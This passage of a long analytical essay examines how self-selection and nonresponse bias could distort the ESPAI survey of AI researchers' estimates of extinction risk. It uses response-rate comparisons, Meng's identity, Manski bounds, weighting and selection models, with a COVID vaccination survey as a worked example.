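"The future of AI progress" accurately described much of the survey, but it left out the questions about human extinction, which made the headlines. A researcher might reasonably want to know beforehand that her answer will go into a statistic about that risk.

ESPAI had some safeguards. The Ethics Committee of the University of Bonn approved the project, the organisers promised to anonymise the results, and respondents could skip every question except the one about the long-run impact of HLMI. Unfortunately, this meant that anyone who objected to assuming that HLMI will exist had to answer that question anyway or leave the survey.

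Vagueness may also reduce trust in the organisers, which matters when they want to survey the same field again. ESPAI's response rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. In the December 2024 wave, about a tenth of those invited replied, according to the Czech technology site Smartmania. Distrust is only one possible reason for the decline, and researchers may instead be getting tired of surveys.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the e-mail vague and describe the survey fully on its first page, including the questions about extinction. People can then give informed consent before they answer anything, and the organisers can count how many leave at that point.

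Better still, an organiser could measure how much the topic matters by sending a random tenth of the sample an invitation that openly mentions catastrophic risk and everyone else the vague version. If the response rates were equal, ESPAI's 2023 numbers would give about 280 responses to the open invitation and 2,500 to the vague one. The difference between the two groups' shares of worried respondents would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If the results were close, future surveys could be open about their subject without much loss.

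### Open links and personal contacts

A private link limits how much enthusiasts can skew the sample. The people who wrote to AI Impacts on behalf of their colleagues could only ask whether an invitation had arrived. With an open link, they could have forwarded the survey to everyone they knew who shared their interest, and nobody could have calculated a response rate.

Researchers may recruit openly when no list of the target population exists, as with staff at the leading AI companies. AIWI, a group that studies how such staff raise concerns, has an anonymous survey open to any employee of six companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It plans to confirm that respondents work there by using "verified entry points" tied to the way it recruits. This may keep impostors out, but an employee with a concern to report still has more reason to take part than a contented colleague.

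Recruiting through personal contacts allows even more selection. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

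Palisade acknowledges that its sample is unrepresentative. According to Smartmania, it approached people through its own contacts, mainly people with something to say agreed to take part, and members of safety teams are over-represented. When Smartmania described the series, Palisade had published 12 of the 22 interviews it had recorded. It had also said publicly that it broadly agreed with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and accused the AI companies of gambling with people's lives.

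Irving's estimate is far above the median (10%) and mean (18%) of the 1,489 answers to the question about extinction or severe disempowerment in ESPAI's December 2024 wave. We can't infer from this whether laboratory staff are more worried than other researchers, because Palisade could have found people like Irving even if most of their colleagues considered the risk negligible.

The interviews are better evidence of how some insiders reason. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly reduced the risks, and Mary Phuong of DeepMind encourages viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. They could not have made these remarks in a questionnaire that only had room for a percentage.

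Interviewers can use cold e-mails and payment to reach experts outside their own circle, even for long interviews. For *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, the interviewer recruited 11 researchers this way and spoke to each for 40 to 60 minutes. Six of them had had papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. Eleven people are too few for useful percentages, and the interviewer presented reasons to worry about long-term risks during the conversations, which may have influenced what the researchers said.

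## Checking whether the people who did not answer differ

Most researchers will probably ignore even a good invitation. Nobody knows what the 15,681 people who gave no answers to ESPAI in 2023 would have said about the risks of AI. Organisers can look for signs that these people differ from the respondents, but every available check can miss a serious bias.

### Why the response rate isn't enough

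Some people have complained that ESPAI's 15% response rate is low. AI Impacts replies that it is normal or even high for this kind of survey. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. A 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which recruited AI researchers in a similar way, had a response rate of 4%.

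This suggests that AI Impacts was good at recruiting respondents, but not that they were representative. The response rate shows how many people didn't answer but not how different their answers would have been, and that difference can vary between questions in the same survey. For example, ESPAI had a response rate of 15%, and its respondents would give a poor estimate of how many AI researchers work in industry, because industry researchers replied less often than academics. The same respondents might give a good estimate of how many researchers think progress has sped up.

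Groves and Peytcheva (2008), in *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias*, combined 59 studies designed to estimate the size of nonresponse bias. According to a report from the US National Academies, they found very little correlation between the size of the bias and the nonresponse rate. The report notes that if the two had been strongly related, organisers could have reduced bias simply by trying harder to get replies. Groves, Brick and colleagues (2008), in *Issues Facing the Field*, also call nonresponse rates poor indicators of error, and look for better measures of how well respondents represent everyone else.

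A very high response rate offers some protection. If 95% of people reply, the missing 5% can't change a percentage by more than 5 points. A 15% response rate gives no such guarantee, although surveys with even lower rates have sometimes been accurate.

We can't tell from the 59 studies how biased ESPAI is. To measure nonresponse bias, researchers need information about the people who didn't reply, such as an official record of whether they voted. There are no official records of what people think about human extinction, so the checks on ESPAI have to be less direct.

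### Comparing known traits

Grace and colleagues took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and used public information to determine (or guess) each person's gender, region, number of citations, PhD start year and type of employer. They report some differences relative to non-respondents and others relative to everyone invited. The third column of the table converts both kinds into approximate response rates, using the overall rate of 15%, so that they can be compared.

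| Group | Reported difference | Approximate response rate | Answers from this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | 10% | Median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as in academia |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | 10% | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the base rate | 10% | 59% gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least 5%, compared with 58% of all respondents |
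| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the base rate | 13% | Median of 10% on the extinction questions among those who took their first degree in Asia, compared with 5% for North America and Europe |

The response rate in the first three rows was about a third lower than average, so the abstract's statement that most groups responded at similar rates is generous. But none of the four differences gives much reason to think that the survey exaggerated the risk. Women made up only about a tenth of the people invited, so their lower response rate can't have changed the results much. Highly cited authors answered much like everyone else. Researchers in Asia were more worried than others and less likely to reply, which, as AI Impacts points out, would have made the reported risk too low.

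The ratios are imprecise. If 10% of the sampled non-respondents were women, the comparison is based on about 59 women who didn't reply and 24 who did. The true ratio could then be anywhere from about 40% to just over 100%, so women may have been almost as likely to respond as men.

Experience might matter more than the number of citations. Among respondents who had spent at least 20 years in their current field, 48% gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 5%, compared with 58% of all respondents. If these experienced researchers are busier and reply less often, the survey slightly overstates how many researchers are worried. For example, if they make up 20% of the field but only 10% of respondents, the 58% figure is about one point too high.

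The main weakness of comparing traits is that it detects a bias in opinion only if the traits are related to opinion. Grace and colleagues found that most of the traits they checked had no statistically significant association with respondents' forecasts about HLMI. Unequal response rates on those traits therefore did little harm, but equal rates would have been weak evidence that the sample was unbiased. If worried researchers replied twice as often as unworried ones in every region, age group and type of employer, the respondents would match the non-respondents on all three traits and the survey would still be badly biased.

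Comparing people on something closely connected to their opinion of AI risk would be more useful. Thousands of people signed two public letters about the dangers of AI in the months before the 2023 survey. Since each invitation contained a private link, the organisers could check whether signatories on their list replied more often than other researchers. They might find only a few signatories, and they would learn little about people with milder worries, but the comparison would directly test whether committed people were over-represented.

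### Asking non-respondents again

Researchers can try to find out what non-respondents think by asking them again, more persuasively. Müller and Bostrom tried this with 28 non-respondents and received three answers.

Three answers are too few to show much about the non-respondents. Even if all three had agreed, as few as about 30% of non-respondents might have shared their view. The other 25 people also ignored or refused the second request, and their opinions may have differed most from those of the respondents.

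A follow-up needs a larger sample and a better incentive. AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 and estimating the effect. For example, it could have offered 400 randomly chosen non-respondents $200 each to answer a few of the survey's questions. If half had replied, the rewards would have cost $40,000, less than half of the roughly $100,000 that AI Impacts says it pays respondents, and the margin of error on a percentage would have been about 7 points.

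The 200 respondents to such a follow-up would represent the 85% of invited people who did not answer the main survey, so the overall estimate would depend much more on them than on the 2,778 who did. If 45% of the follow-up respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% in the main survey, the best estimate for everyone invited would be 47% (0.15 × 58 + 0.85 × 45).

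Reluctant respondents may also answer less carefully. Olson, Feng and Witt (2008), in *When do nonresponse follow-ups improve or reduce data quality?*, write that researchers have worried about this for at least four decades without establishing whether it is true. If people in a follow-up gave lower probabilities than the original respondents, they might be less worried, or they might have typed the first number that came to mind to collect the payment.

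### Using late answers as a substitute

A cheaper method is to compare early replies with late ones. In *Estimating Nonresponse Bias in Mail Surveys* (1977), Armstrong and Overton examined the idea that people who reply late, or only after a reminder, resemble people who never reply. If answers change steadily from the earliest replies to the latest, an analyst can extend the trend to estimate how the people who never replied would have answered.

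Suppose 60% of the people who reply to the first e-mail are worried about some risk, compared with 55% of those who reply after one reminder and 50% of those who reply after two. The trend suggests that fewer than half of the people who never reply are worried. Armstrong and Overton tested this kind of extrapolation on published mail surveys. It correctly predicted the direction of the bias and estimated its size better than assuming there was none.

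ESPAI would be well suited to this check. About half of the respondents in 2022 replied only after a reminder. If the same was true in 2023, about 1,400 people replied early and 1,400 replied late. That is enough to measure how much the share of worried people differs between the two groups, to within about 4 percentage points. The organisers would need only the date of each reply. Grace and colleagues don't include this comparison in their appendix on participation bias.

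Even if early and late respondents gave the same answers, non-respondents might have answered differently. Someone who answered ESPAI a day before it closed may simply have been busy, and may have little in common with a person who thinks surveys about the future of AI are a waste of time. Using the trend also means extrapolating from the 15% who answered to the 85% who didn't.

### People who left partway through

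In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 researchers who opened the ESPAI questionnaire (15%) decided not to take it. AI Impacts explains that they could see at most three pages before having to answer something, and that only the third page mentioned human extinction. Many of them had probably left before reaching that page.

This group is too small to cause a large bias, but it could change the median of 5%. In the extreme case, all 492 would have given "extremely bad" outcomes of HLMI a probability below 5%. Adding them to the 2,704 people who answered that question would then lower the share who gave at least 5% from 58% to 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%. Most of the 492 probably left for reasons unrelated to AI risk, so the true effect is likely much smaller.

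Of the people who started the survey, 95% finished it. Grace and colleagues report that the question people skipped most often was about when machines could do the job of an AI researcher. AI Impacts considers a worst case, in which the least worried 5% of respondents left before the end and the least worried 5% of the others skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

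This argument is much weaker for the 2022 survey, which only 536 of 738 respondents (73%) finished. In that survey, 559 people answered the question about the long-run impact of HLMI, and 48% of them gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least 10%. If the other 179 had all answered and given less than 10%, the share would have been 36%, slightly below the 38% reported for 2023. That assumption is extreme, but some of the apparent fall in concern between the two surveys may have come from the change in how many people reached the question.

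AI Impacts also argues from the low drop-out rate in 2023 that not many researchers avoided the survey because they disliked questions about extinction. If many had, others should have left when they reached those questions, and almost nobody did. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because someone who has already spent ten minutes on a survey and expects $50 for finishing it has good reasons to continue even if the questions are annoying. Van Erven, for example, took part despite his objections.

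More importantly, 15,189 people never opened the questionnaire. They make up 97% of the missing answers, and drop-out tells us very little about them.

### Respondents who had thought little about the subject

AI Impacts' best argument relies on a question about how much thought people had given to the "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines". The five possible answers ranged from "very little" ("I can't remember thinking about this") to "a great deal" ("This has been a particular interest of mine").

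If people already worried about AI had dominated the responses, respondents who had barely thought about the subject should have given much lower probabilities. AI Impacts found that those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave a median answer of 5% to the extinction questions, the same as for all respondents. People who have hardly considered a subject are unlikely to be motivated by strong feelings about it to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey, and they are also less likely to know who the organisers are.

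This is convincing evidence that committed worriers did not create the 5% median. Only 10.3% of respondents had given the subject "a great deal" of thought, which supports the same conclusion. AI Impacts treats this figure as a rough upper limit on the share of AI safety researchers in the sample. If everyone in that 10.3% gave "extremely bad" outcomes of HLMI at least 10%, and we removed them all, 53% of the remaining respondents would still have given at least 5%, so the median would not change.

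Other figures are less secure. Removing the same people would reduce the share who gave at least 10% from 38% to 31%. AI Impacts' argument was about the median, so we should be careful about using it to defend every number in the survey.

The argument also doesn't rule out self-selection among people who had thought little about AI risk. If 40% of this group would give a probability of at least 5%, and they were twice as likely to reply as the other 60%, they would make up 57% of the group's respondents (80 out of every 140). The group's median respondent would then give at least 5%, even though most people in the group would give less.

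Worried people might reply more often even if they had hardly thought about the subject, perhaps because they are more anxious about new technology in general or more willing to speculate about the distant future. People who consider such speculation pointless might delete an e-mail about "the future of AI progress" whatever it says about risk. If they would also have given low probabilities, their absence raises the result.

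The respondents who had barely thought about AI's social impacts are the least likely to have joined the survey because of their opinions, but they also have the least basis for their estimates. Their answers are therefore much more useful for testing whether the sample is biased than for estimating how dangerous AI is.

### How strong is the case for bias?

AI Impacts agrees with its critics that worried researchers were probably more likely to take the survey and that some sceptics stayed away, but it doubts that this changed the results much.

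AI Impacts points out that if researchers took part because they recognised the organisation and shared its concerns, this should have happened most often where it is well known. It expects more recognition among people who studied in the United States than among those who studied in Europe or Asia. Yet the median answer to the extinction questions was at least 5% in every region, and was highest among people who had studied in Asia.

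AI Impacts also points out that it added four new publication venues in 2023, bringing in many researchers less likely to have seen the survey before. The overall results on extinction were similar to those of 2022. Separate risk estimates for researchers from the old and new venues would make this evidence more persuasive, but Grace and colleagues compare the two groups only on the timing of AI progress. The two groups' forecasts for HLMI differed by about three months, and most of their forecasts for individual tasks were also very close.

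These replies work better against the claim that a small group of activists produced the headline result than against the milder criticism that worried researchers everywhere were somewhat more likely to respond to the survey. In that case, the answers could look similar across regions, employers and venues and still all be too high. None of ESPAI's published checks can rule this out. AI Impacts considers a substantial effect implausible, but agrees that nonresponse bias is hard to eliminate.

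### Two tables that contradict each other

Anyone who uses the data on prior thought should know about a problem in the appendix of the ESPAI paper. One table shows how many people in each group gave more than a 10% chance to extremely good or extremely bad outcomes of HLMI. Another gives the median probabilities for what appear to be the same groups. Here are the results from Grace and colleagues side by side:

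| Amount of prior thought | Outcome | Gave more than 10% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very little" or "a little" | Extremely good | 68% | 10% |
| "Very little" or "a little" | Extremely bad | 34% | 5% |
| "A lot" or "a great deal" | Extremely good | 41% | 15% |
| "A lot" or "a great deal" | Extremely bad | 71% | 5% |

The last row is impossible. If 71% gave more than 10%, the median must be above 10%, not 5%. The third row has the opposite problem, because a median of 15% means at least half gave more than 10%. The first row is also inconsistent, though only because a median of exactly 10% doesn't fit with 68% giving *more* than 10%.

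The 71% figure also conflicts with the survey's main results. Of all 2,704 respondents, 38%, or about 1,030, gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 10%. The table of percentages covers 621 people who had thought little about the subject, 34% of whom gave at least 10%, and 1,113 who had thought a lot about it, 71% of whom did. If these figures were correct, the two groups would account for about 1,000 of the 1,030. Only about 30 of the remaining 970 or so respondents, or 3%, would then have given at least 10%. That is very hard to believe, because most of them had presumably thought about the subject more than the first group and less than the second.

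The simplest explanation is that someone swapped the 41% and the 71%, and that "more than 10%" should say "at least 10%", a mistake that the paper makes elsewhere. All four rows would then be consistent. The share of people who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance would be 34% among those who had thought little about the subject, about 37% among those in the middle and 41% among those who had thought a lot about it. This pattern is much more plausible, but the explanation is still a guess. The January 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues contains the same figures in both tables, so it doesn't show which are right.

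AI Impacts' argument about the 5% median still holds because it uses answers to the separate extinction questions. On those questions, the median was 5% among people who had thought little about the subject and 9% among those who had thought a lot. The contradiction matters more for the paper's claim that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. The extinction medians are consistent with that claim, but if the two percentages were swapped, the difference on the HLMI question is only 7 points instead of 37.

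Even a correct figure would be hard to interpret because, as Grace and colleagues note, thinking about AI may make people worried, or worried people may spend more time thinking about it. They have published the anonymised survey data, so other researchers can recalculate the percentages. Until someone does, it would be a mistake to quote the 71% as evidence of what well-informed researchers believe.

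## Calculating how far self-selection could move the result

None of the checks on ESPAI shows what the missing researchers think, but we can calculate how different their opinions would have to be to overturn a result, and then ask whether a difference that large is plausible.

### The basic formula

Let *f* be the share of invited people who answer. The average for everyone invited is then a mixture of two averages:

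everyone's average = *f* × respondents' average + (1 − *f*) × non-respondents' average

Subtracting this from the respondents' average gives the nonresponse bias:

bias = (1 − *f*) × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

The bias is the share of people who didn't answer multiplied by the gap between their average answer and the respondents'. The formula also works for percentages, because a percentage is an average in which everyone counts as 1 (worried, say) or 0 (not worried).

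The formula works for the invented field of 20,000 researchers, half of whom are worried. Of the 3,000 who reply, 2,000 (67%) are worried, which leaves 8,000 worried people among the 17,000 who don't reply (47%). The gap between the two groups is 19.6 percentage points. Multiplying that by 0.85, the share who don't reply, gives 16.7 points, which is the difference between the survey's 67% and the true 50%.

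With a response rate of 15%, a 10-point gap between respondents and non-respondents produces a bias of 8.5 points. With a response rate of 70%, the same gap would produce a bias of 3 points.

### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes the same error as a product of three terms:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of opinion among everyone invited, which is close to 0.5 for a yes-or-no opinion that divides people about evenly. The correlation between answering the survey and holding the opinion is *ρ*, which is positive if people with higher opinion values are more likely to answer.

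We can derive the identity by giving everyone on the list a 1 if they answered and a 0 if they didn't. The covariance between this number and people's opinions is *f* × (respondents' average − everyone's average), so dividing it by *f* gives the error. A covariance is also the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the ones and zeros is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing *ρ* × √(*f*(1 − *f*)) × *σ* by *f* gives Meng's formula.

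This is algebra, so it holds for any survey whose respondents answer accurately, but it doesn't give the value of *ρ*. Meng points out that nobody can estimate *ρ* from the survey alone, because everyone in the data answered. It can be calculated only if the true result becomes known some other way, as it does after an election. Using the 2016 US presidential election, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it to a large survey. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 2.3 million people (1% of eligible voters) would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

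It is hard to judge by intuition whether a correlation is small. In the invented field, where worried people reply twice as often as others, *ρ* is only 0.14. Even if only worried people replied, *ρ* could not exceed 0.42. If the two response rates were 2% and 1% instead of 20% and 10%, the bias would be the same, but *ρ* would fall to 0.04.

It is easier to think about how many times as likely one group is to reply as the other. If worried people are *r* times as likely to reply, then

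odds of being worried among respondents = *r* × odds of being worried among everyone invited

where the odds are the worried share divided by the rest. In the invented field, the odds are 1 among everyone and 2 among respondents, so *r* is 2.

### How 250,000 answers can be worth fewer than ten

We rarely learn how wrong a large survey was. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, covers a case where we can. In early 2021, three online surveys asked American adults whether they had been vaccinated against COVID-19 while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting the doses.

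| Survey | Typical number of answers | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points |

By the end of May, the Delphi–Facebook survey put the vaccinated share at 70%, and the CDC's count put it at 53%, according to Harvard University's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). The survey's margin of error was too small to see on a graph. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April its weekly sample was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people. As a rough check, the typical error of a random sample of *n* yes-or-no answers is about 0.5/√*n*, which matches the 17-point gap in May when *n* is about 9.

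The CDC's count could be slightly off too, but even if it was wrong by 5%, Delphi–Facebook's error would still be at least 14 points. Axios–Ipsos's small size doesn't explain why it did better, because two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the CDC figure. Axios–Ipsos drew its respondents from a panel recruited by post from a list of addresses, and the polling company Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to panellists who had none.

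Calculated for a population of roughly 255 million American adults, the correlation behind Delphi–Facebook's 17-point error was only about 0.01. If respondents reported their vaccinations accurately, vaccinated people were about twice as likely as unvaccinated people to be in the sample (the odds of being vaccinated were 70/30 in the sample and 53/47 among all adults), a difference that could arise without a campaign by enthusiasts.

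The errors also grew, from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the two large surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. A biased survey can measure change accurately only if the bias stays the same. This is a reason for caution about the fall between 2022 and 2023 in the share of ESPAI respondents who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance.

### The worst case for ESPAI

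For ESPAI 2023, *f* is 2,778/18,459, or 0.1505. Of the respondents, 38% gave "extremely bad" outcomes of HLMI at least a 10% chance. The most extreme possibilities are that none of the non-respondents would have done so, or that all of them would:

- lowest possible share: 0.1505 × 38% = 5.7%
- highest possible share: 0.1505 × 38% + 0.8495 × 100% = 90.7%

Economists often call these Manski bounds, after Charles Manski. They require no assumption about why people didn't answer, but here they rule out very little. Their extremes are implausible because they assume that all 15,681 non-respondents agree.

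Less extreme assumptions give narrower ranges. If the non-respondents' share is within 10 points of the respondents', the true figure is between 29.5% and 46.5%. If it is within 20 points, the range is 21% to 55%.

These calculations and the ones that follow cover only the 18,459 authors with working addresses, so they leave out any coverage error. They assume that every non-respondent has an opinion and could have given a number, and they take the respondents' answers at face value. They also use the overall response rate, although only 2,704 people answered this question. Using that number instead would make *f* 0.1465 and change the limits to 5.6% and 90.9%.

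### Tipping points

Another approach is to start from a claim and calculate how much bias would make it false. Grace and colleagues report that 57.8% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least 5%, which is why the median is 5%. For the median of everyone invited to be lower, fewer than half of them must give at least 5%. This happens if the share among non-respondents is below

(50% − 0.1505 × 57.8%) / 0.8495 = 48.6%

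The gap between the two groups would then be about 9 points. With *σ* at 0.5, Meng's identity gives a correlation of 0.078/(2.376 × 0.5), or 0.066. The odds formula gives an *r* of 1.37, so the median would fall below 5% if people who give at least 5% were more than 37% more likely to reply than people who give less. Reply rates of 17.4% and 12.7%, for example, differ by about that much.

The same method works for other claims:

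| Claim about everyone invited | Share in the survey | False if the share among non-respondents is below | How many times as likely to reply these people would have to be | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least half give 5% or more | 57.8% | 48.6% | 1.4 | 0.066 |
| At least a third give 5% or more | 57.8% | 29.0% | 2.7 | 0.22 |
| At least a quarter give 10% or more | 38% | 22.7% | 1.8 | 0.13 |
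| At least a tenth give 10% or more | 38% | 5.0% | 5.5 | 0.39 |

The first claim, the one in the headlines, is the most fragile. A 37% difference in response rates is not large. About 10% of researchers in industry replied, compared with 15% overall, and if opinion about AI risk affected response rates as much as working in industry did, that would be enough to lower the median. The main evidence against a bias of this size is that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject had the same median answer on the extinction questions.

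The last claim is very hard to overturn. It would be false only if about 57% of the researchers who give at least 10% had replied, compared with 10% of everyone else. That would be an extraordinarily high response rate for an e-mailed survey, and the invitations didn't mention risk.

The claim that "many AI researchers see a real risk of catastrophe" would hold under far more bias than the claim that "the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5%". If "many" means a large number of people, nonresponse bias cannot make the first claim false, because more than 1,000 researchers gave an answer of 10% or more.

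Suppose selection in ESPAI was as strong as in the Delphi–Facebook survey, with worried people about twice as likely to reply. The share of the field giving at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome would then be about 40% instead of 58%, so the median would be below 5%. The share giving at least a 10% chance would fall from 38% to about 23%, which is still nearly a quarter of the field. There is no particular reason to think selection was this strong in ESPAI, but it was in a well-funded survey on a different subject.

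Bias could also run in the other direction, since people worried about AI might be less willing to answer strangers' questions about it. For the median to rise to 10%, at least 52% of non-respondents would have to give 10% or more, which is 14 points above the share of respondents who did.

### What a correlation of 0.05 would cost

With *ρ* at 0.05, the error in a percentage near 50% would be 0.05 × 2.376 × 0.5, or about 5.9 points. The true share giving at least 5% would then be about 52% instead of 57.8%. A *ρ* of 0.05 results if 17% of the people who would give at least 5% reply and 13% of the others do.

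To find the random sample with the same typical error, set the square of Meng's formula equal to *σ*²/*n* and solve for *n*:

equivalent random sample ≈ *f* / ((1 − *f*) × *ρ*²) = 0.177/0.0025 ≈ 71

So a modest difference in willingness to reply would make 2,778 answers about as accurate as 71 random ones. The usual margin of error is about 12 points for 71 answers and a little under 2 for 2,778. Even in a random sample of this size from the same list, *ρ* would typically be about 0.007 above or below zero by chance.

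Self-selection would also move the mean answers. Grace and colleagues report a mean of 16.2% for the first extinction question, with a standard deviation of 23 points. With a correlation of 0.05, the mean would be about 2.7 points too high.

Self-selection makes estimates of what the whole field thinks less accurate. An experiment within the survey, such as randomly assigning respondents different question wordings, still benefits from the full number of answers because the same self-selection affects every version.

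### Correcting the result by weighting

Weighting counts each respondent from an under-represented group as more than one person and each respondent from an over-represented group as less than one. A respondent's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the respondents.

Bradley and colleagues give enough detail about the Household Pulse survey of late March 2021 to work through an example. The last column contains the survey's own estimates of vaccination in each group.

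| Education | Share of US adults | Share of respondents | Weight | Vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 39% | 14% | 2.8 | 39% |
| Some college | 30% | 32% | 0.9 | 44% |
| Four-year degree | 19% | 29% | 0.7 | 54% |
| Postgraduate | 11% | 26% | 0.4 | 67% |

The average vaccination rate is 52% using the respondents' shares and 47% using the population's. People with degrees were more likely to answer and to be vaccinated, and weighting removes the bias this caused.

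The Census Bureau already weighted its results by education, age, sex, race and state, but in May they were still 14 points too high. Weighting by education removes the bias only if, within each level of education, the people who answered were vaccinated as often as those who didn't. Evidently they were not, even after the other adjustments. Bradley and colleagues suggest that the survey may have under-represented people in rural areas and supporters of one political party, and it did not weight for either.

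They also tested how much the weights mattered compared with the recruitment. When they weighted one wave of Axios–Ipsos only by age and gender, roughly as Delphi–Facebook did, the error rose by 1 point, which left the estimate 2 points too high. Delphi–Facebook's estimate was 11 points too high in the same period. Most of Axios–Ipsos's advantage therefore came from whom it had recruited.

Weighting also reduces precision, because the result depends heavily on the few people with large weights. Household Pulse's weights multiplied its sampling variance by more than four, which left 75,000 answers with roughly the precision of 16,000.

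In ESPAI, giving more weight to the under-represented industry researchers would hardly change the median answer to the extinction questions, because their median was the same as the academics'.

The problem is more serious when people decide whether to answer because of the opinion the survey measures. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher famous for his criticism of AI research, was a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference whose attendees Müller and Bostrom surveyed. He refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Giving extra weight to another philosopher of the same age probably wouldn't make up for his absence and could make the bias worse, because a philosopher who was willing to answer probably didn't share Dreyfus's opinion.

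(Not every non-respondent was like Dreyfus. The three people who gave in to Müller and Bostrom's second request all expected HLMI earlier than the average for their group.)

Weighting by opinion would solve the problem, but it requires already knowing the population's opinion. Another American survey did something similar from June 2021, when it began weighting its answers to match the CDC's vaccination figures. Nobody has a comparable count of worried AI researchers. Signatures on the public letters about AI risk might be the nearest substitute, but weighting by these would correct only for an excess of committed campaigners.

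### Selection models

The economist James Heckman developed a method in the 1970s for cases where people's reasons for responding are related to their answers. It uses one equation for whether a person responds and another for what they would say, and allows the unmeasured causes of both to be correlated. For example, someone who is anxious about new technology might be more likely both to open the survey and to give a high risk estimate.

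To estimate this correlation reliably, the analyst needs something that affects whether people respond but not their opinions. For example, an organiser could randomly divide a list into two groups and pay only one. Random assignment makes the groups alike, so if paid and unpaid respondents give different answers, payment probably changed who replied.

In an invented example, 10% of the unpaid group reply and give a catastrophe an average probability of 11%, while 20% of the paid group reply and give it 10%. If payment deters nobody, half of the paid respondents would have replied anyway and half replied because of the money. The second half must have given an average of 9%, since the average of 11% and 9% is 10%.

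This tells us about people whom money can persuade, but 80% of the list still hasn't answered. Heckman's method fills the gap by assuming that the unmeasured causes follow a bell curve. It then follows that

respondents' average = everyone's average + *c* × *λ*

where *c* is the unknown strength of the selection and *λ* is a number that depends only on the response rate. It is 1.75 when 10% reply, 1.40 when 20% reply and 0 when everyone does. The two groups therefore provide two equations:

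11 = everyone's average + 1.75*c*

10 = everyone's average + 1.40*c*

Solving them gives a *c* of about 2.8 and an average of about 6% for the whole list. This implies that the people who never reply would say about 5%. They gave no answers, so this number depends entirely on assuming a bell curve, which is doubtful for answers like ESPAI's, where most people give low numbers and a few give very high ones.

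### Could ESPAI's payment experiment do this?

AI Impacts ran almost exactly this experiment in its 2023 pilot, with about 1,000 people in each group. The $50 reward raised the response rate and probably didn't change anyone's opinion about extinction, though it might have changed how carefully they answered. In principle, then, the payment is suitable for use in a selection model.

The pilot was too small to give a precise corrected average. In the invented example, a 1-point difference between the paid and unpaid averages changed the estimate for the whole list by about 4 points, and differences due to chance are magnified in the same way. With 1,000 people in each group and answers as widely spread as on ESPAI's extinction question, the margin of error on the corrected average would be about 24 points. Reducing it to 5 points would require more than 20,000 people in each group, which is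 more than AI Impacts had on its whole list. The comparison would also have to leave out anyone in the unpaid group who replied after AI Impacts offered them the money too.

A much larger reward would reduce the margin of error more than a larger sample would. Suppose 1,000 people were offered nothing and 10% replied, while another 1,000 were offered $200 each and half replied. The margin of error would be about 5 points, because the model would extrapolate much less. The rewards would total $100,000, roughly what AI Impacts already pays respondents.

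Grace and colleagues use the pilot only to decide whether to pay people, and their appendix on participation bias doesn't compare the answers of the paid and unpaid groups. The anonymised data are public, so if they show who was in which group, other researchers could at least check whether the paid respondents were less worried.

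## Wording questions about events that have never happened

The calculations so far take every answer at face value. That is reasonable when people already know the answer, as they do when someone asks their age. Few people have a probability of human extinction in mind before they are asked for one. ESPAI's respondents spent about 15 minutes on the whole questionnaire. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part, told Scientific American that he didn't think most of them were doing a careful risk analysis.

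Many respondents probably formed their estimate while answering. To do that, they had to imagine a course of events, which they drew partly from the question itself. Psychologists have studied for decades how this changes the answers.

### Leaving causes out and spelling them out

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. One group saw six kinds of cause, such as a flat battery or a faulty ignition, and a seventh branch called "all other problems". Out of every 100 failures, they put about 8 under "all other problems". A second group saw the same diagram with three of the six causes removed. The first group had attributed 39 failures to those three causes, so the second group should have put about 47 under "all other problems", but they put 14 there. Experienced car mechanics also underestimated what was missing.

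Some of this may be sensible, because people assume that whoever drew the diagram included the important causes. But respondents may make the same assumption about a list of AI risks, when the organisers have no special knowledge of which risks are important.

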